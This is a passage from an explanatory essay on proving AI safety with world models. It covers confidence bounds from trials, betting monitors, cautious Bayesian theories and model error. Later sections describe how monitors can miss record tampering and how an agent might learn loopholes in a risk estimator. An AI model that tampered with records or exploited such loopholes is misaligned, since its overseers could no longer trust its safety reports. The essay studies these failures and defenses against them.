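| 1 in 1,000 | 2,100 | 2 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 7,400 | 4 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 78,000 | 16 |

When the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 10 after each harmful trip and by about 0.9991 after each safe one. Two harms trigger an alarm if they occur within about the first 1,790 trips, which happens slightly more than half the time. The monitor can detect a claim that is wrong by a factor of ten quite quickly, but only after people have been hurt, which is too late if a single harm would be a catastrophe.

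Direct trials can also support the bound. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 trips would pass without harm only 5 percent of the time, so a record of 30,000 harmless trips supports the bound with 95 percent confidence. Even a system ten times safer than claimed has a 26 percent chance of failing this test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The record supports that limit with only 63 percent confidence. With 95 percent confidence, the limit is about three per million miles.

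A world model can reduce the number of trials needed to bound the risk of a rare harm by dividing the harm into more common events. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the standard engineering argument that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Suppose a car is dangerous only when its camera and its radar fail on the same trip. If each fails on at most 1 percent of trips, and the failures are independent, both fail on at most 1 in 10,000 trips. About 370 trips without a failure of either sensor support both 1 percent limits at a joint confidence of 95 percent. Testing the 1 in 10,000 limit directly would take 30,000 trips.

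Most of this saving comes from the assumption of independence. In a credal world model, the corresponding claim is that the radar fails with probability at most 0.01 even after the camera has failed. Testing this requires trips on which the camera fails. If that happens on 1 percent of trips, collecting 370 of them takes about 37,000 trips, which is more than the direct test requires. Engineers can cover the camera on purpose, but this won't reproduce a fog that blinds both sensors. If such a fog occurs on 1 percent of trips and nothing else causes a failure, each sensor fails at exactly the rate the model allows, but both fail together 100 times as often as the proof assumes.

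A monitor is more useful here, because it can bet on double failures without waiting for an injury. A bettor who guesses the true rate multiplies their wealth by 100 at the first double failure, which is enough to raise an alarm about four times out of five. If most double failures end with the car stopping safely, the monitor will probably reveal the error before anyone gets hurt. So the model helps most when the events that lead to harm are common enough to observe.

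### A model that is slightly wrong

Validity is a strict condition, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest in a footnote how to allow for errors. If a proof shows that a policy is safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they say one should believe that the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is 0.37. A bound of 99.99 percent over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 1 in 10 million.

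The formula holds if the probability of an error at each step is at most ε, given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall probability of an error at each step, the guarantee could be zero, because the model could be certain to fail at exactly one of the 1,000 steps, with every step equally likely. If the model is instead either right at every step or wrong at every step, an ε of 0.001 gives a guarantee of 0.999 for any number of steps.

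The remark also has a version that concerns distance from the sets. Suppose that after every history, some member of the model's set gives every event a probability within ε of the true one. Each step then behaves as that member predicts with probability at least 1 − ε, and does something else otherwise. Hence

P(harm) ≤ β + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This bound holds for an invalid model, but it is usually pessimistic because it treats every deviation as harmful. How much an error of 0.001 matters depends on where it occurs. If the model rules out collisions but each step really has a collision probability of 0.001, 63 percent of 1,000-step runs include a collision, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first one. If instead a move succeeds with probability 0.851 and the model allows at most 0.85, the error will hardly affect most safety claims, and the best bettor typically needs about 760,000 moves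 to detect it.

A developer can estimate ε from data, but that estimate has its own δ. The fact that a monitor has raised no alarms for a while is not enough to establish that ε is small.

### Cautious theories in place of a fixed set

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative that starts from a prior over theories of the world. It describes a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. The committee's average estimate of a danger can be far too low if the member with the right theory is in the minority. Its highest estimate can't be too low, but using it could let a single far-fetched theory block every action. The paper therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that the data leave plausible.

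Theories are ranked by posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data so far. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. This α is not a false-alarm probability. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.30, respectively. The average estimate, weighted by posterior probability, is about 0.008. The cautious estimate is the highest probability of harm given by any plausible theory. With α = 0.05, the third theory is excluded and the cautious estimate is 0.01. With α = 0.01, all three are included and it is 0.30.

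The main theorem assumes a countable list of theories that includes the true one. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those used for the cautious estimate, so the estimate is never too low. If the three theories started with equal priors, this guarantee holds with a probability of about 85 percent for α = 0.05 and about 97 percent for α = 0.01.

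The proof also uses betting. A bettor who bets against the true theory using the prior-weighted average of all the theories has wealth equal to the true theory's prior divided by its current posterior. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Unless it does, the true theory's posterior stays above δ times its prior, which is enough to keep the theory on the list. The data need not be independent, and the result provides the number that is missing when a monitor simply raises no alarm. The δ must again be added to the risk.

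The guarantee requires great caution when the true theory has a small prior. In the experiment, an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 steps, and a reward above some threshold causes an explosion that ends the run. The agent considers 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95 percent guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the safety filter rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. For values in between, the filter performed much like one that used the average estimate. At the larger values of α, the cautious estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a harm probability of 0.5, it was usually too low when α was large.

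The method has no safeguard against a list that omits the true theory. Bayes' rule compares the theories only with one another, so some theory is always the most plausible, even if all of them predict badly. A betting monitor could help by testing the set of surviving theories as a whole. Bengio and colleagues mention the open problem of deriving bounds from theories that explain only part of the evidence, so that no single theory has to be completely right. Kosoy's incomplete models do this for prediction.

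### Causes that nobody modelled

The most obvious objection to these proofs is that the world is too complicated for anyone to write down a model that contains the truth. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give three replies. First, a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, and the proved bound then reflects that uncertainty. Second, if an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough for planning, so good models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

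The first reply works only for uncertainty that the modeller thought to include. A modeller who overlooked fog would not have widened the right interval. The second reply shows less than it seems to, because a plan can succeed if one route to its goal is predictable, while a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. The AI's predictive ability may also lie in a network that nobody can turn into an auditable model. The third reply is the strongest, because a regulator can dispute an explicit assumption and a monitor can bet against it. But other approaches need not state a risk of 1 in 10,000, and such a precise figure may lead people to trust a system more than its assumptions justify.

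Some errors cannot be detected from the data. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when harm is recorded. The two make identical predictions as long as the recording works, and if it fails, the wrong theory fits the data better. A monitor that reads the same sensors would miss the same errors. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering with the records as a harm in itself and keeping both theories on the plausible list, so that the system avoids even the first act of tampering.

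### Sets too wide to prove anything

Widening the sets makes the first premise more likely to hold but the second harder to prove. On the windy line, the interval from 0.55 to 0.95 would be valid, but it lowers the guaranteed probability of five successful moves to the left from 0.116 to 0.050, which is too low for most specifications. Bengio and colleagues' filter has the same problem when it rejects nearly everything. They list overcaution first among their open problems and mention a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one possible solution.

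Dalrymple and colleagues reply that different parts of a model can have different levels of precision. A model might use narrow intervals for a car's brakes and wide ones for pedestrians. Uncertainty also doesn't always affect the result. Liell-Cock and Staton demonstrate this with the Monty Hall problem. A player picks one of three doors, and a host who knows which door hides the prize opens one of the other two, never revealing the prize. When both of those doors are empty, the host's preference between them is completely unknown. The probability of winning by switching is still exactly 2/3, because the unknown preference cancels out.

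Another suggestion is to verify the system for a limited period of operation, then verify it again before it continues. If the upper probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 at each step, it is about 0.1 percent over 10 steps and 9.5 percent over 1,000. Safety is easier to prove for a shorter period, but over 100 successive periods of 10 steps the upper probability is still about 9.5 percent. Dividing the time reduces the risk only if people use the pauses to improve the model or stop a system that looks unsafe.

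### Systems that change their environment

Deploying a system may change the world so that data collected beforehand no longer describes it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite evidence that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and they think users of powerful AI should assume such changes will happen. A credal world model can cover such changes if its sets already include aggressive drivers, but a confidence set estimated from polite drivers may exclude aggressive ones, however large the sample.

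Optimisation makes this worse, because a policy chosen for looking safe in the model will tend to use actions whose danger the model underestimates. If a developer estimates separate 95 percent intervals for 100 actions, about five will miss the true value on average, and the search for a good policy may favour those actions. The remedy is to set the confidence level jointly for all 100, which makes the intervals wider. Bengio and colleagues worry that the agent could also actively learn to find loopholes in a neural network that estimates the risk.

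To handle a changing world, Dalrymple and colleagues mainly propose monitoring the model and handing control to a backup system when observations contradict it. This limits how long the system runs on a broken model, but harm can still occur before the alarm. Switching off isn't always safe, as with a car on a motorway, so the backup needs its own safety proof. They want that proof to rest on weaker assumptions about the environment. For a car that slows down and pulls over when its sensors disagree, the proof may need no assumption about how often the sensors fail, but it must still assume that the brakes work and that there is somewhere to stop.
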